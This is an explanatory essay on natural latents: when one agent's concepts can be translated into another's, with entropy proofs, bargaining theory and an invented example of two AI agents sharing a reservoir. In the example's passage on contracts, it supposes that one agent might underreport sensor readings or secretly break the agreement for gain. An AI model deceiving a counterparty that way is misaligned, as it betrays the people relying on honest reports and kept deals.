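# Shared concepts between AI agents: what natural latents offer to communication, contracts and bargaining, and what they leave unsolved

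## What do two agents with different concepts need before they can make a deal?

AI agents are programs that pursue goals over many steps, and they increasingly work alongside agents that other companies built. Two such agents may have learned about the world separately and may use different concepts to describe it. To trade, share a resource or settle a dispute, each has to know what the other's words refer to. In *Natural Latents*, Wentworth and Lorell (2025) proved conditions under which one agent can be sure that its concept can be expressed in terms of the other's concepts. They call a concept that meets these conditions a natural latent. Their result concerns translation, but a deal requires much more, and the theory of games and bargaining is needed for the rest.

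### Models and latents

A generative model is a probabilistic account of how observations come about. It contains observables, which an agent can record, and usually also latent variables (latents), which the agent cannot observe directly but which help explain the observations. *Why Care About Natural Latents?* gives the example of two agents, Alice and Bob, who look at the same series of numbers. Alice models the numbers as rolls of a biased die. The bias is a latent because nobody sees it, though every roll gives some evidence about it. Bob models the numbers with a big neural network, which computes many internal quantities (activations) from its input and uses them to produce a forecast. Whenever the two try to set up a bet, their odds agree.

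Each model assigns a probability to every possible set of observations, and these probabilities form its predictive distribution. Wentworth and Lorell assume that Alice and Bob agree on odds, meaning that their models have the same predictive distribution over some part of the world. The agents may disagree about other parts, and their latents may be completely different.

Two agents can make identical forecasts from very different internal models. Suppose Alice starts by treating every possible bias of the die as equally likely. After n rolls, of which k came up six, her probability of another six is (k + 1)/(n + 6). After 100 rolls with 30 sixes, that is 31/106, or about 29 per cent. Suppose Bob's network only counts how often each face has come up and applies the same formula. Bob's forecasts will match Alice's on every bet, however long the series runs. Yet Bob's model contains only six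 tallies, with no separate representation of the die or its bias, so an engineer who opened the network to look for "the bias of the die" would find nothing under that name. The tallies still give a good estimate of the bias for anyone who knows to divide them by the number of rolls.

### Quine and the limits of shared predictions

This problem is familiar from the philosophy of science. Quine (1975), in *On empirically equivalent systems of the world*, asked whether two theories could imply all the same observations and still be genuine rivals. Wentworth and Lorell start from Quine and note that models can agree on every testable prediction yet "use radically different internal structures".

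How much this matters depends on whether a translation exists. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Willard Van Orman Quine* gives Quine's trivial case, in which the words "molecule" and "electron" are swapped throughout a physical theory. The new theory ascribes to electrons what the old one ascribed to molecules, but its predictions are the same because neither word occurs in any report of an observation. A dictionary with two entries is enough to translate between the theories. A pair of theories that match on all observations but that no dictionary can reconcile would be more troubling. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Willard Van Orman Quine*, Quine called it "an open question" whether our best theory of the world has such a rival, although he is often credited with the view that it does. The natural latents work needs only the weaker claim that equal predictions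 do not guarantee equal internal structure, which Bob's six tallies already establish.

Quine raised a related difficulty about words. A foreign sentence that speakers utter when a rabbit runs past might mean "There's a rabbit", or it might mean "There are undetached rabbit parts". Both translations are true on the same occasions. Asking the speaker which one is right does not help, because the answer needs translating too. Quine still thought people could communicate. As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy explains, he judged success by two outward signs, smooth conversation and predictable reactions.

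That test is probably too easy for two agents about to sign a contract. Quine's rival translations agree on every possible occasion, but two agents have compared their usage only on the occasions that have arisen. They can talk smoothly for months while attaching different meanings to a term, and the difference may surface the first time something happens that neither planned for.

Translation between two agents' concepts can be perfect, partial or impossible, and information theory measures the degree with entropy. Entropy is uncertainty measured in bits. A fair coin toss has one bit, a roll of a fair die has about 2.6, and an outcome already known has none. The general formula is −Σ p log₂ p, where p ranges over the probabilities of the outcomes. The conditional entropy H(Y|X) is the average uncertainty about Y that remains after learning X, so it is zero when X determines Y and small when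 X nearly does. After enough rolls, Bob's tallies leave very little entropy in the bias (rounded to some sensible precision), and in that sense they contain Alice's concept.

### Two data centres and one reservoir

In this invented example, Alice and Bob are now AI agents that each run a data centre. Both centres draw cooling water from one reservoir and return it warmer, so each agent's computing heats the other's water. Without an agreement, the reservoir warms to 26 °C and both centres have to slow their processors. Alice's hardware is old and works best with water at 18 °C. Bob's hardware tolerates 24 °C, and for every degree the reservoir is kept below that, Bob has to give up paid computing work. The agents want to agree on a temperature. Alice's model has a latent for the reservoir's temperature. Bob's model is a neural network that forecasts the same sensor readings equally well,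 but no one has labelled any part of it "temperature".

Game theory describes such a situation by listing the players, their options and their payoffs, which are numbers measuring how good each outcome is for each player. A Nash equilibrium is a combination of choices in which no player can gain by changing only its own choice. Suppose first that each agent chooses between running at full load and holding back. The table gives the payoffs, Alice's first, under two assumptions about how much harm an overheated reservoir does.

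| Alice | Bob | Overheating slows both centres (Prisoner's Dilemma) | Overheating shuts both centres (Chicken) |
|---|---|---|---|
| holds back | holds back | 3, 3 | 3, 3 |
| full load | holds back | 4, 0 | 4, 1 |
| holds back | full load | 0, 4 | 1, 4 |
| full load | full load | 1, 1 | 0, 0 |

Alice and Bob face a Prisoner's Dilemma. If Bob holds back, Alice gets 4 from running at full load and 3 from holding back. If Bob runs at full load, she gets 1 from full load and 0 from holding back. Full load is better for Alice either way, and the same goes for Bob. The only Nash equilibrium is therefore for both to run at full load, although both would prefer the outcome in which both hold back. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Prisoner's Dilemma* discusses a version with many players, the tragedy of the commons, in which farmers ruin a shared pasture because each prefers to graze one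 more cow there. It also points out that the argument requires each player to know only its own payoffs. So Alice and Bob could understand each other's concepts perfectly and still both run at full load.

In Chicken the two lowest payoffs are swapped, so the best reply to full load is to hold back. The game is named after two drivers who head straight for each other, each hoping the other will swerve. It has two equilibria in which one agent runs at full load and the other holds back, and each agent prefers the one in which the other holds back. In a third equilibrium both randomise, and with these payoffs each runs at full load half the time. The reservoir then overheats in a quarter of cases, and each agent gets 2 on average, less than the 3 each would get if both held back. A driver who visibly throws the steering wheel out of the window wins if the other driver can still swerve. The incentive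 to do this first leads to what the literature calls commitment races.

Once the agents can negotiate, they must settle which deal to make as well as whether to hold back. Nash (1950), in *The Bargaining Problem*, studied two individuals who can "collaborate for mutual benefit in more than one way". The disagreement point is the outcome if they fail to agree. Nash set both payoffs there to zero, so each party's payoff from a deal is its gain over no deal. For Alice and Bob, the disagreement point is a reservoir at 26 °C. Suppose that any ceiling from 18 to 24 °C leaves both better off than that. Alice wants a low ceiling and Bob wants a high one, so they can agree to avoid 26 °C and still disagree about which ceiling to set.

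Nash's solution is for idealised bargainers who are highly rational and equally skilled, and who each fully know the other's tastes. In the case he treated, neither can affect the other's well-being without the other's consent. That condition fails in the reservoir example, where Alice can heat Bob's water without his agreement and so can threaten him. Nash also assumed, without saying so, that the bargainers agree on what the objects are. In his worked example, Bill and Jack barter things like a book, a whip and a pen, and a table gives the value of each object to each man. Both men know which object is the pen, but two agents with different concepts cannot assume they would identify the objects in the same way. They may also need translation to know each other's tastes. People care about friends and trees, as *Why Care About Natural Latents?* observes, and these are latents in their models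 of the world. If an AI agent's goals have the same form, knowing its tastes requires translating some of its concepts.

### From a proposal to a deal that holds

Suppose Alice proposes to keep the reservoir's temperature at or below 21 °C, and Bob accepts. For the deal to work, the agents need terms that mean the same to both, a way to check compliance, a way to choose 21 over other numbers, and a reason to keep the agreement.

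Two agents can agree on a term without noticing that they mean different things by it. In spring the water is well mixed, and sensors at the surface and on the floor give the same reading, so it makes no difference whether Bob's network tracks the surface temperature or the average. By August the surface has warmed to 24 °C while the depths stay at 17 °C. If Alice meant the surface and Bob meant the average, Alice may find a breach where Bob finds none, though neither has cheated. *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* (2025) distinguishes miscoordination, in which agents with the same goal fail to cooperate, from conflict, in which agents with different goals fail to cooperate. A mismatched term is enough to cause miscoordination. Even if Alice and Bob had both wanted 21 °C, she could have worked to bring the surface to that temperature while he worked on the average.

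Understanding a term doesn't give an agent the facts needed to check it. Suppose both agents mean the average temperature of the whole reservoir, but Alice has sensors along only one bank and depends on Bob for readings from the other. Bob has a motive to report those readings as lower than they are. A better definition of "average" would not give Alice the evidence she needs to check them.

Agents that share a language and have good evidence can still fail to agree on which deal to make. A ceiling of 19, 21 or 23 °C would serve both agents better than none, but they still have to agree on one. *A high-level model of AI bargaining* (DiGiovanni, 2026) treats bargaining as any attempt to resolve a dispute over resources, from litigation to the allocation of computing power. In this model, the agents report their demands and what each will do if the talks fail. If the demands are compatible,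 they split the resource to match. If one agent insists on 50 per cent and the other on 70, both fall back on their outside options, which may include open conflict. Talks can break down in this way even though DiGiovanni assumes, for simplicity, that every commitment is fully credible and that the agents have no private information in the economist's sense.

Alice and Bob need a reason to keep the deal, and in the Prisoner's Dilemma they have none. Signing doesn't change their payoffs, so an agent that secretly runs at full load while the other holds back still gets 4 instead of 3. A penalty could change those payoffs, and so could the prospect of further dealings. An agent might also alter its own program so that it can no longer break the agreement, but it would then have to convince the other agent that it had done so.

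These requirements depend on one another. A penalty for overheating the reservoir needs a check to trigger it, and a temperature ceiling that nobody can check is hardly worth proposing. Both the check and the penalty depend on shared terms, because they have to apply to what the agents agreed on. But shared terms don't supply the other requirements, as the Prisoner's Dilemma shows.

Wentworth and Lorell developed natural latents for the problem of terms. Their paper is about when concepts carry over between humans and AI systems, between cultures, and from an old scientific theory to its successor. *Why Care About Natural Latents?* adds two uses: interpreting the internals of neural networks, and building AI systems that learn what humans value. Neither work contains a bargaining game or a theory of promises. The theorems start with two agents that make the same predictions about two parts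 of the world, such as the water near Alice's bank and the water near Bob's. They identify the latents in Alice's model that Bob's latents must determine, provided that Bob's latents fully explain how the two parts vary together. Temperature is a standard example, because separate chunks of a gas at equilibrium have the same temperature. A well-mixed reservoir should behave similarly, but one that has settled into warm and cold layers should not.

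## When can one agent's concept be expressed in another's?

Wentworth and Lorell want Alice to have a guarantee that her latent is a function of Bob's. If it is, anyone who knows the value of Bob's latent can work out the value of hers, so Bob can already express her concept. Because Alice cannot look inside Bob's model, the guarantee has to hold whichever latent he uses.

### Mediation and redundancy

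The theorems assume that Alice's and Bob's models make the same predictions about at least two observables, X₁ and X₂, such as readings from two places or two times.

A latent mediates between X₁ and X₂ if the two are independent for anyone who knows its value. Suppose Carol flips a coin of unknown bias 2,000 times. Her first 1,000 flips (X₁) help to predict the next 1,000 (X₂), because a surplus of heads suggests that the coin favours heads. If she already knew the bias, the first batch would not help her predict the second, so the bias mediates between them. Wentworth and Lorell require both agents' latents to mediate, since the point of a generative model is to explain why observations are correlated.

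A latent is redundant over X₁ and X₂ if each alone determines it. The colour of a bicycle in a photograph is roughly redundant, because a viewer can recover it from any one of several small patches of the picture. A natural latent is both a mediator and redundant.

Both conditions allow for error, which Wentworth and Lorell measure in bits. The mutual information I(X;Y) is the average number of bits by which learning Y reduces uncertainty about X, that is, H(X) − H(X|Y). The conditional version, I(X;Y|Z), is the same reduction for someone who already knows Z. For a latent Λ and two observables, the errors are:

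- **Mediation error:** I(X₁;X₂|Λ), the information that X₁ and X₂ still carry about each other for someone who knows Λ.
- **Redundancy error:** H(Λ|X₁) and H(Λ|X₂), the uncertainty about Λ that remains for someone who has seen only one of the observables.

The mediation condition sets a minimum on what a latent contains, and the redundancy condition sets a maximum. A mediator must contain everything that X₁ and X₂ share, even partially, but it may also contain unrelated information, such as the result of a die roll. A redundant latent can contain only what an observer could recover in full from X₁ alone and also from X₂ alone. It may contain less than that. For example, a latent that never changes is perfectly redundant but carries no information about X₁ or X₂.

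### Why a mediator determines a redundant latent

In an earlier version of the work, Wentworth and Lorell describe a mediator as the only pipe through which information can pass between X₁ and X₂. If an observer can find the same fact separately in X₁ and in X₂, it must have passed through the pipe, so anyone who knows the mediator can find it too.

Their proof uses diagrams. *Stability of natural latents in information theoretic terms* restates the theorem without them, and a proof in terms of entropy takes only a few lines. The quantity of interest is H(R|M), where M is a mediator and R is a redundant latent.

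1. By the definition of mutual information, H(R|M) = I(R;X₁|M) + H(R|M,X₁). Extra knowledge never raises entropy on average, so the last term is at most H(R|X₁).
2. Adding X₂ to R cannot reduce the information it carries about X₁. So I(R;X₁|M) is at most I(R,X₂;X₁|M), which equals I(X₁;X₂|M) + I(R;X₁|M,X₂).
3. Nothing can carry more information about R than there is uncertainty about R. So I(R;X₁|M,X₂) is at most H(R|M,X₂), which is at most H(R|X₂).

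Putting these together gives

H(R|M) ≤ I(X₁;X₂|M) + H(R|X₁) + H(R|X₂).

If M mediates exactly and R is exactly redundant, the right-hand side is zero and M determines R. If the conditions hold only approximately, the uncertainty about R given M is at most the sum of the three errors. Each error involves only one of the two latents, so the bound holds however Alice's latent and Bob's vary together. This is useful because the latents belong to separate models, and the set-up constrains their joint distribution only through their links to the observables.

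In Wentworth and Lorell's coin example, Carol starts by treating every bias between 0 and 1 as equally likely. After each batch of 1,000 flips, she computes the median, which is the side that came up more often. Let R be the median of the first batch and M the bias. M mediates exactly between the two batches. The first batch determines R exactly, and the second nearly does, because the two medians differ only when the coin is close to fair.

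The remaining uncertainty, H(R|X₂), is 0.058 bits. A rough check gives nearly the same figure. A thousand flips determine the bias to within about 0.03, so the median is in doubt only if the bias lies within 0.03 of one half. The prior probability of that is about 0.06, and in that range the median has up to one bit of entropy. Wentworth and Lorell count the larger redundancy error twice, once for each batch, and conclude that the bias determines the median to within about 0.12 bits. Since the first batch has no redundancy error, the inequality above lowers this bound to 0.058 bits. A direct calculation puts the true value near 0.041 bits.

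The two medians disagree in just under 2 per cent of cases. More generally, if the remaining entropy is h bits, the best guess is wrong with probability at most h/2, so a bound of 0.12 bits means an error rate of at most 6 per cent. Although errors are rare overall, and almost absent when the coin is strongly biased, the translation is little better than a guess when the coin is fair.

### From one theorem to a guarantee of translation

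Suppose now that Alice's latent is natural, so it is both a mediator and redundant. Because it is redundant, every mediator determines it. It is therefore the smallest mediator, in the sense that any other contains at least as much information. Wentworth and Lorell call this minimality. By the same theorem, Alice's latent determines every redundant latent because it is a mediator, which makes it the largest redundant latent (maximality). If Bob's latent is natural too, each determines the other. The two latents are then isomorphic, meaning they carry the same information under different labels, as in Quine's example of swapping "molecule" and "electron".

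The guarantee Alice wanted follows from the minimality of her latent. Bob's latent mediates by assumption, so it determines hers, and she doesn't need to know anything else about it.

Wentworth and Lorell also prove the converse: if Alice has this guarantee, her latent must be natural. Bob may use any mediator, and X₁ itself is one, because X₂ adds no information about X₁ once X₁ is known. In the coin example, Bob could use the first batch of flips as his latent. The guarantee makes Alice's latent a function of every latent Bob might use, so it must be a function of X₁ and, by the same argument, of X₂. It is therefore redundant, and since the set-up already required it to mediate, it is natural.

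Memorising raw data is a fair choice of latent, because Bob's network from the die example does something close to it. After the first 1,000 rolls, its six counts contain everything in those rolls that helps predict the next 1,000, so they mediate between the two batches even though they summarise only the first. Alice can be sure of finding her concept in a model like that only if the concept can be recovered from the first batch alone.

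The same counts stop mediating when they cover all the rolls. Someone who knows the totals for 2,000 rolls and has seen 1,999 of them can work out the last one exactly, so the rolls depend on one another once the totals are known. Wentworth and Lorell warn that most subtle mistakes in using natural latents come from details like this. The average frequencies and the bias look like almost the same quantity, but the last few digits of the frequencies carry a lot of information about individual rolls.

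The guarantee holds in only one direction. If Alice's latent is natural and Bob's is a raw record of every sensor reading, Bob can express her concept, but she may be unable to express his. The theorem also shows that a function from Bob's latent to Alice's exists, but does not show how to compute it or how Bob could identify it.

For some purposes Alice needs less than a natural latent. The proof that a mediator determines R needs only that R is redundant. "The water is above 21 °C" does not mediate between two parts of a reservoir, because it leaves out the exact temperature, which both parts share. But if either part alone settles whether the statement is true, any model of Bob's that mediates between them must also settle it. Similarly, Carol's median translates well even though it captures only about one of the 3.9 bits that her two batches share.

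### When natural latents exist

Exact natural latents exist only under a demanding condition. If Λ is redundant, it can be computed from X₁ and also from X₂, so some functions f₁ and f₂ always satisfy f₁(X₁) = f₂(X₂). Wentworth and Lorell call such an equation a deterministic constraint. Mediation then requires X₁ and X₂ to be independent given this shared value. Conversely, if X₁ and X₂ are independent given the shared value in some deterministic constraint, that value is a natural latent.

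In a table of probabilities the condition shows up as separate blocks. Suppose that Alice's and Bob's thermometers show only four possible readings, with these probabilities:

| Alice's reading | Bob: 17 °C | Bob: 18 °C | Bob: 23 °C | Bob: 24 °C |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 17 °C | 1/8 | 1/8 | 0 | 0 |
| 18 °C | 1/8 | 1/8 | 0 | 0 |
| 23 °C | 0 | 0 | 1/8 | 1/8 |
| 24 °C | 0 | 0 | 1/8 | 1/8 |

Either Alice's or Bob's thermometer reading is enough to determine whether the water is cool or warm. Once that is known, the two readings are independent, so learning that Alice's is 17 rather than 18 doesn't help predict Bob's. "Cool or warm" is therefore an exact natural latent.

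Temperature in a gas has approximately this structure. Wentworth and Lorell consider an ideal gas at equilibrium in a fixed container and divide it into chunks that are large compared with a molecule. Measuring any one chunk gives a very precise estimate of the temperature, so different chunks are approximately constrained to give the same answer. Because molecules move chaotically, their positions and speeds in one chunk are nearly independent of those in another some distance away, apart from what the temperature implies about both. In their earlier version, the natural latent was temperature and pressure together, but pressure follows from temperature when the container is fixed and the amount of gas is known.

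In the well-mixed reservoir, let X₁ be the water near Alice's bank and X₂ the water near Bob's. Either is enough to estimate the temperature, and little else links them. Once the water has settled into layers in August, the two sides share a profile of temperatures at different depths instead of a single temperature. Both the surface temperature and the average are functions of this profile, so Bob's latent determines both. Bob can therefore express whichever one Alice means, but this doesn't identify which one she means.

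Other natural latents link an earlier time to a later one. Wentworth and Lorell give the example of a random process in which one part of the state almost never changes over some period while the rest is thoroughly scrambled. The stable part should be an approximate natural latent between the state at the start of the period and the state at the end.

Exact natural latents almost never exist when there is noise. *Two classical answers to what do two variables share* gives the example of a fair bit X₁ and a copy X₂ that is replaced with a fresh random bit 1 per cent of the time. The mutual information falls only from 1 bit to 0.955. But there is no longer any non-constant quantity that both Alice, who sees X₁, and Bob, who sees X₂, can compute with certainty, because every combination of values can now occur. Gács and Körner introduced this strict notion of common information in 1973. In 1975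 Wyner introduced a different one, the least information a latent needs to mediate exactly. An exact natural latent exists only when both measures equal the mutual information, so there is none if X₂ differs from X₁ 10 per cent of the time, when the Gács–Körner measure is zero, the mutual information is 0.531 bits and Wyner's measure is 0.873 bits.

Approximate natural latents have limits as well. *Approximate natural latents have exact prices* measures what it calls the remainder, I(Λ;X₂|X₁), which is what X₂ would still add to someone's knowledge of the latent after they had seen X₁. For any latent and any pair of observables,

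I(Λ;X₂|X₁) + I(Λ;X₁|X₂) = I(Λ;X₁,X₂) − I(X₁;X₂) + I(X₁;X₂|Λ).

The left-hand side is the sum of the two remainders. The right-hand side contains the information that the latent carries beyond what the observables share, and the mediation error. Both remainders can be small only if the latent contains little unshared information and leaves little unexplained.

If two quantities have a joint Gaussian distribution with correlation ρ, the best latent that mediates exactly has a remainder of ½ log₂(1 + ρ) bits on each side, which is about 0.46 bits at ρ = 0.9 and approaches half a bit as ρ approaches 1. If the latent may also leave some correlation unexplained, the larger of these two errors can fall to about a fifth of a bit for highly correlated quantities, but no further. Wentworth and Lorell's redundancy error is never smaller than the remainder, so these lower limits apply to their conditions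 too.

The biased die has the same half-bit limit. If Alice and Bob each see a long run of rolls, pooling their data doubles the sample and halves the variance of the estimated bias, which adds half a bit of information however long the runs are. More data therefore doesn't bring the bias closer to a natural latent in absolute terms, though half a bit matters less when the concept carries more information. For Carol's coin, 1,000 flips provide about 4.4 bits of information about the bias, and the missing half-bit concerns digits too fine for 1,000 flips to resolve. Rounding the bias makes it easier to recover from a single batch, but the batches then share information about the dropped digits that the rounded value doesn't explain.

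A small error also doesn't prove that the agents share anything interesting. A constant latent has no redundancy error, and its mediation error is I(X₁;X₂). Two single flips of Carol's coin share only about 0.08 bits, so a constant latent is natural to within 0.08 bits even though it explains nothing. The coin's bias would explain the correlation, but nobody can estimate a bias from one flip. Wentworth and Lorell conclude that two flips have no good natural latent. An approximate natural latent is informative only when its errors are small compared with the information the observables share.

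How the data is grouped therefore matters, because the proven error bound grows with the number of observables. Treating 1,000 rolls as 1,000 separate observables gives a poor bound. Wentworth and Lorell recommend treating the first 500 rolls as one observable and the last 500 as another, since each half is enough for a reasonable estimate of the bias.

### What the agents must already agree on

The theorem is robust to errors in mediation and redundancy, but it assumes that Alice's and Bob's predictions match exactly. In a discussion of the paper, Wentworth and Lorell say they have no corresponding result for agents whose predictions match only approximately. They suggest that a version based on program length partly avoids this limitation.

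The difficulty is called "tiny mixtures". In a simple case, X₁ and X₂ are two data files, each 100,000 bits long. Alice believes that the files are random and independent. Bob believes the same, except that he allows a 0.1 per cent chance that the second file is a copy of the first. Their probabilities for any event differ by at most 0.1 percentage points.

In Alice's model the files are independent, so a constant latent is exactly natural. In Bob's model that latent leaves about 100 bits of mutual information unexplained, because there is a 0.1 per cent chance that the files share 100,000 bits. A better latent for Bob takes the value "no copy" if the files are independent and otherwise records the contents of the duplicated file. It mediates exactly, and it is very nearly redundant because someone who has seen one file knows everything about the latent except whether there was a copy, an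 uncertainty of 0.011 bits.

Alice and Bob thus almost agree in their predictions, and each has an excellent natural latent. But hers contains no information about his, which has an entropy of about 100 bits. Longer files would make this gap arbitrarily large. The gap is an average, and it comes from rare cases, because on 999 occasions out of 1,000 Bob's latent has the value "no copy" and there is nothing to translate. That may not matter for casual conversation, but when agents plan for unusual events, one of them could lack a concept for the event when it happens.

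*A robust natural latent over a mixed distribution is natural* offers a partial solution for a weighted mixture of distributions. If the same latent stays approximately natural when the weights change, it is approximately natural for each distribution in the mixture. Bob's latent meets this condition because its redundancy error is at most one bit whatever probability one gives to copying, which is tiny compared with a 100,000-bit file. Alice could adopt it too, even though she expects its value always to be "no copy". Her constant latent fails once copying has appreciable weight. This suggests that Alice should prefer concepts that would still work if she were somewhat wrong about the world, though she can only test them against alternatives she has thought of.

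Alice and Bob must also agree on how to divide their observations into X₁ and X₂. Wentworth and Lorell call this assumption crucial and do not derive it from anything more basic. If the observations of the layered reservoir are divided by bank, the natural latent is a temperature profile. If they are divided by depth, with the surface in one observable and the deep water in the other, most of the profile is no longer redundant, because surface readings are poor predictors of deep-water temperatures. If Alice divides the water by bank and Bob divides it by depth, they may each find a good natural latent, but the theorem does not guarantee that the two match. A reader who reviewed the earlier version favourably also found it unclear how to pick out the observables from a general stream of data.

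This may not be much of an obstacle for well-instrumented systems. Two data centres, for example, can agree on which sensor belongs to which bank before they agree on anything abstract. But agents that have different sensors, or that share only a stream of text, would have to agree on the division first, and they might need shared concepts to do that.

Finally, Bob's latent has to mediate. A neural network that predicts well must use the relevant information somewhere, but an engineer who picks out one layer or one group of neurons cannot be sure that it contains all of that information. If Bob's candidate latent leaves 0.3 bits of correlation unexplained, the inequality allows up to 0.3 bits of Alice's concept to be missing from it, on top of any redundancy errors.

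### Latents that contain noise

Wentworth and Lorell's earlier work used a weaker form of redundancy, which required only that someone who had seen X₁ would learn little or nothing more about the latent from X₂. X₁ did not have to determine the latent. They call latents that meet this weaker version "stochastic" natural latents and those that meet the stricter version "deterministic" ones.

The weaker version, a stochastic natural latent, can include irrelevant noise. Given enough flips of a coin, the bias is approximately a stochastic natural latent, but so is the bias together with the rainfall in Honolulu on some date in 2033, or the bias together with a roll of an unrelated die. All three contain the same information about the flips, but nobody can work out the rainfall from the die roll, so the second latent cannot be expressed in terms of the third. Wentworth and Lorell later called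 their first paper mediocre, mainly because its guarantees depended on stochastic latents and needed a confusing caveat throughout.

The deterministic version might exclude too much. A reader's comment on *(∃ Stochastic Natural Latent) Implies (∃ Deterministic Natural Latent)* illustrates the problem with air temperature, which affects both whether a mirror fogs and whether a person has goose pimples. Temperature accounts for the correlation between the two, and someone who has seen the mirror learns almost nothing more about the temperature from the person's skin. But neither observation reveals the exact temperature. If fogging and goose pimples begin at nearly the same temperature, a better latent is whether the air is cold enough to fog the mirror, since either observation nearly determines that. Wentworth and Lorell conjectured that wherever an approximate stochastic natural latent exists,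 an approximate deterministic one with comparable errors also exists.

Wentworth and Lorell offered a bounty for a proof in April 2025 and published their own that August. It multiplied the error by about 9. Jeremy Gillen and Alfred Harwood then found a flaw in an intermediate step, which Wentworth and Lorell could not repair.

The conjecture is now a theorem. In August 2026 Lorell, in *Redux stochastic natural latent implies deterministic*, announced a proof for two observables, which he had produced over about a month with the help of large language models. Lean, a language in which a computer checks every step of a proof, verified it. Someone else who had formalised the conjecture independently adapted the proof to that version and checked it there as well. In the notation above, with V for the stochastic latent and D for its deterministic replacement, the theorem is that some D always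 satisfies

I(X₁;X₂|D) + H(D|X₁) + H(D|X₂) ≤ C × [I(X₁;X₂|V) + I(V;X₂|X₁) + I(V;X₁|X₂)],

where C is the same constant for every distribution. Lorell's proof gave C = 1771. Further Lean proofs soon reduced this to 698 and then to 96, and others established that C cannot be smaller than about 1.95. Another contributor extended the result to any number of observables, with a bound that depends on how many there are.

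The theorem is more useful when C is smaller. If the stochastic errors add up to 0.01 bits, a constant of 96 allows the deterministic errors to reach nearly a full bit, enough to lose the answer to a yes-or-no question. A constant of 2 would limit them to at most 0.02 bits. Lorell's numerical experiments suggest the best constant is close to 2.

Replacing V with a deterministic latent D may mean trading one kind of error for another. Claude Opus 5, an AI model made by Anthropic, found a counterexample to a stricter conjecture, in which D must leave no more correlation unexplained than V did. In the counterexample, X₂ is a noisy copy of a fair bit X₁, and V reveals X₁ with a small probability and is otherwise blank. V therefore explains a little of the correlation with very little redundancy error. A deterministic latent cannot reveal the bit only occasionally, so it is either constant and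 explains less than V, or it varies and has a redundancy error that can be any number of times greater than V's.

### Condensation

Sam Eisenstat's theory of condensation is another way to match concepts. Demski (2025), in *Condensation*, compares it to organising notebooks at an information desk, where each notebook is tagged with the questions it helps to answer and a clerk must fetch every notebook relevant to a visitor's questions. A good arrangement minimises the amount of text to fetch for every combination of questions. Kirchner (2026), in *Elementary condensation*, gives an example with three words that share a topic, each being "cat" or "dog" if the topic is animals, and "hammer" or "saw" if it is tools. Storing each word separately takes 2 bits per word, so a question about two words requires fetching 4 bits. Storing the topic once, with tags for all three words, reduces this to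 3 bits, the minimum. Eisenstat assumes that both agents start from the same observed variables and the same probabilities, and that each arranges its latents so that every question requires fetching only the minimum number of bits. He proves that the agents' concepts then match, in the sense that, for any set of variables, the latents tagged with at least those variables in one arrangement determine the corresponding latents in the other. When the arrangements are only nearly optimal, the match is approximate and information may leak into neighbouring concepts. Gillen and Chiang (2026), in *A summary of condensation and its relation to natural latents*, show that the agreement between two exact natural latents is a special case in which a single latent carries all the shared information. Condensation can also handle several layers of concepts, such as the position of one cluster of points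 within a larger group. But a perfect arrangement still requires each shared latent to be recoverable from any one of the variables it is tagged with, which is the redundancy condition again. Eisenstat (2026), in *Research directions in condensation*, lists more realistic examples among the things the theory still needs.

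## How can agents agree on what a word refers to after a few examples?

Even when Bob's model contains Alice's concept, the agents still have to work out which of his concepts her word refers to. People can do this from very few examples. A toddler who has heard someone call an animal a cow once or twice can usually point out another cow.

A learner with no expectations about meanings could never learn a word from a few examples. Suppose a toddler sees images of a million bits each. There are 2^1,000,000 possible images, and a word could in principle apply to any set of them. A labelled image shows only whether that one image is in the set, so the learner would need a label for every image. Wentworth and Lorell conclude that people must consider only a tiny fraction of the possible meanings. One reader suggested a weaker conclusion, that the range of meanings may be vast as long as speaker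 and listener expect the same few to come up. For example, someone on Earth who hears "the moon" assumes it means Earth's moon, even though the galaxy contains many others.

### Ordering a drink in a foreign bar

Wentworth and Lorell study the problem using the example of a customer in a foreign bar who likes the look of someone else's drink but doesn't know its name. The customer points and asks for "one of those". The bartender checks by finding a drawing of the drink on the menu, the customer nods, and the drink that arrives is the kind the customer had in mind. The order could easily have gone wrong. If the customer sorted drinks by colour and the bartender by strength, the customer might have pointed at a blue drink and got a pink one with the same alcohol content.

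Both characters are Solomonoff inductors, idealised learners that consider every program that could have produced their data and trust shorter programs more. No real computer could complete that search. The Kolmogorov complexity K(x) of a string x is the length in bits of the shortest program that outputs x, and K(y|x) is the length of the shortest program that outputs y when given x. K(y|x) is small when little extra information is needed to produce y from x. It replaces the conditional entropy used in the probabilistic theorems.

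Let x₁, …, xₙ be complete descriptions of individual drinks. Each inductor looks for a string Λ that the drinks have in common and strings φ₁, …, φₙ for their individual details, such that a fixed computer reproduces xᵢ from Λ and φᵢ. Λ is a natural latent if it meets two conditions to within a few bits:

- **Mediation:** Λ and all the φᵢ together are as short as any such description of the whole set of drinks.
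- **Redundancy:** for each drink, Λ and some string of details are as short as any such description of that drink alone.

Suppose ten drinks follow one recipe, which takes 1,000 bits to write down, and each drink also has 5,000 bits of random detail, such as the positions of its bubbles. The table compares three candidates for Λ.

| Λ contains | Bits to describe all ten drinks | Bits to describe drink 2 alone |
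|---|---|---|
| the recipe | 51,000 | 6,000 |
| the recipe and the details of drink 1 | 51,000 | 11,000 |
| the recipe with 400 bits missing | 54,600 | 6,000 |

Only the recipe reaches the minimum in both columns. A Λ that includes the bubbles of drink 1 wastes 5,000 bits on drink 2, and if Λ omits part of the recipe, all ten detail strings have to repeat that part.

If the customer's Λ and the bartender's Λ′ are both natural over the same drinks, Wentworth and Lorell prove that K(Λ|Λ′) and K(Λ′|Λ) are both at most on the order of ε + ε′ + log K(x₁,x₂), where ε and ε′ are the errors in the two conditions. A short program can therefore turn either latent into the other. In the example the logarithm is about 13 bits, though the bound also has an unstated constant factor. A reviewer found the work interesting but noted that it lacked a proof that such latents exist, and suggested a construction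 much like the recipe example, in which one fixed program runs on long random strings and is probably natural over the outputs.

The bartender fills the order by combining Λ′ with fresh random detail. The new drink fits Λ′ as well as the old ones did. Since Λ and Λ′ carry nearly the same information, the drink also fits what the customer expects.

### Why pointing at one drink is enough

When a bar serves several kinds of drink, an agent also has to sort them into groups. Wentworth and Lorell imagine eight drinks, with one latent that is natural over drinks 1, 2, 5 and 7, another over drinks 3 and 4, and a third over drinks 6 and 8. Drinks in different groups share no information, so describing them together is no shorter than describing them separately.

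Only one grouping has this structure. Drinks in the same group share information because they all share the group's latent, while drinks in different groups share none. Which pairs of drinks share information therefore determines the groups, so both inductors will find the same ones. The theorem then ensures that the two inductors' latents for each group match.

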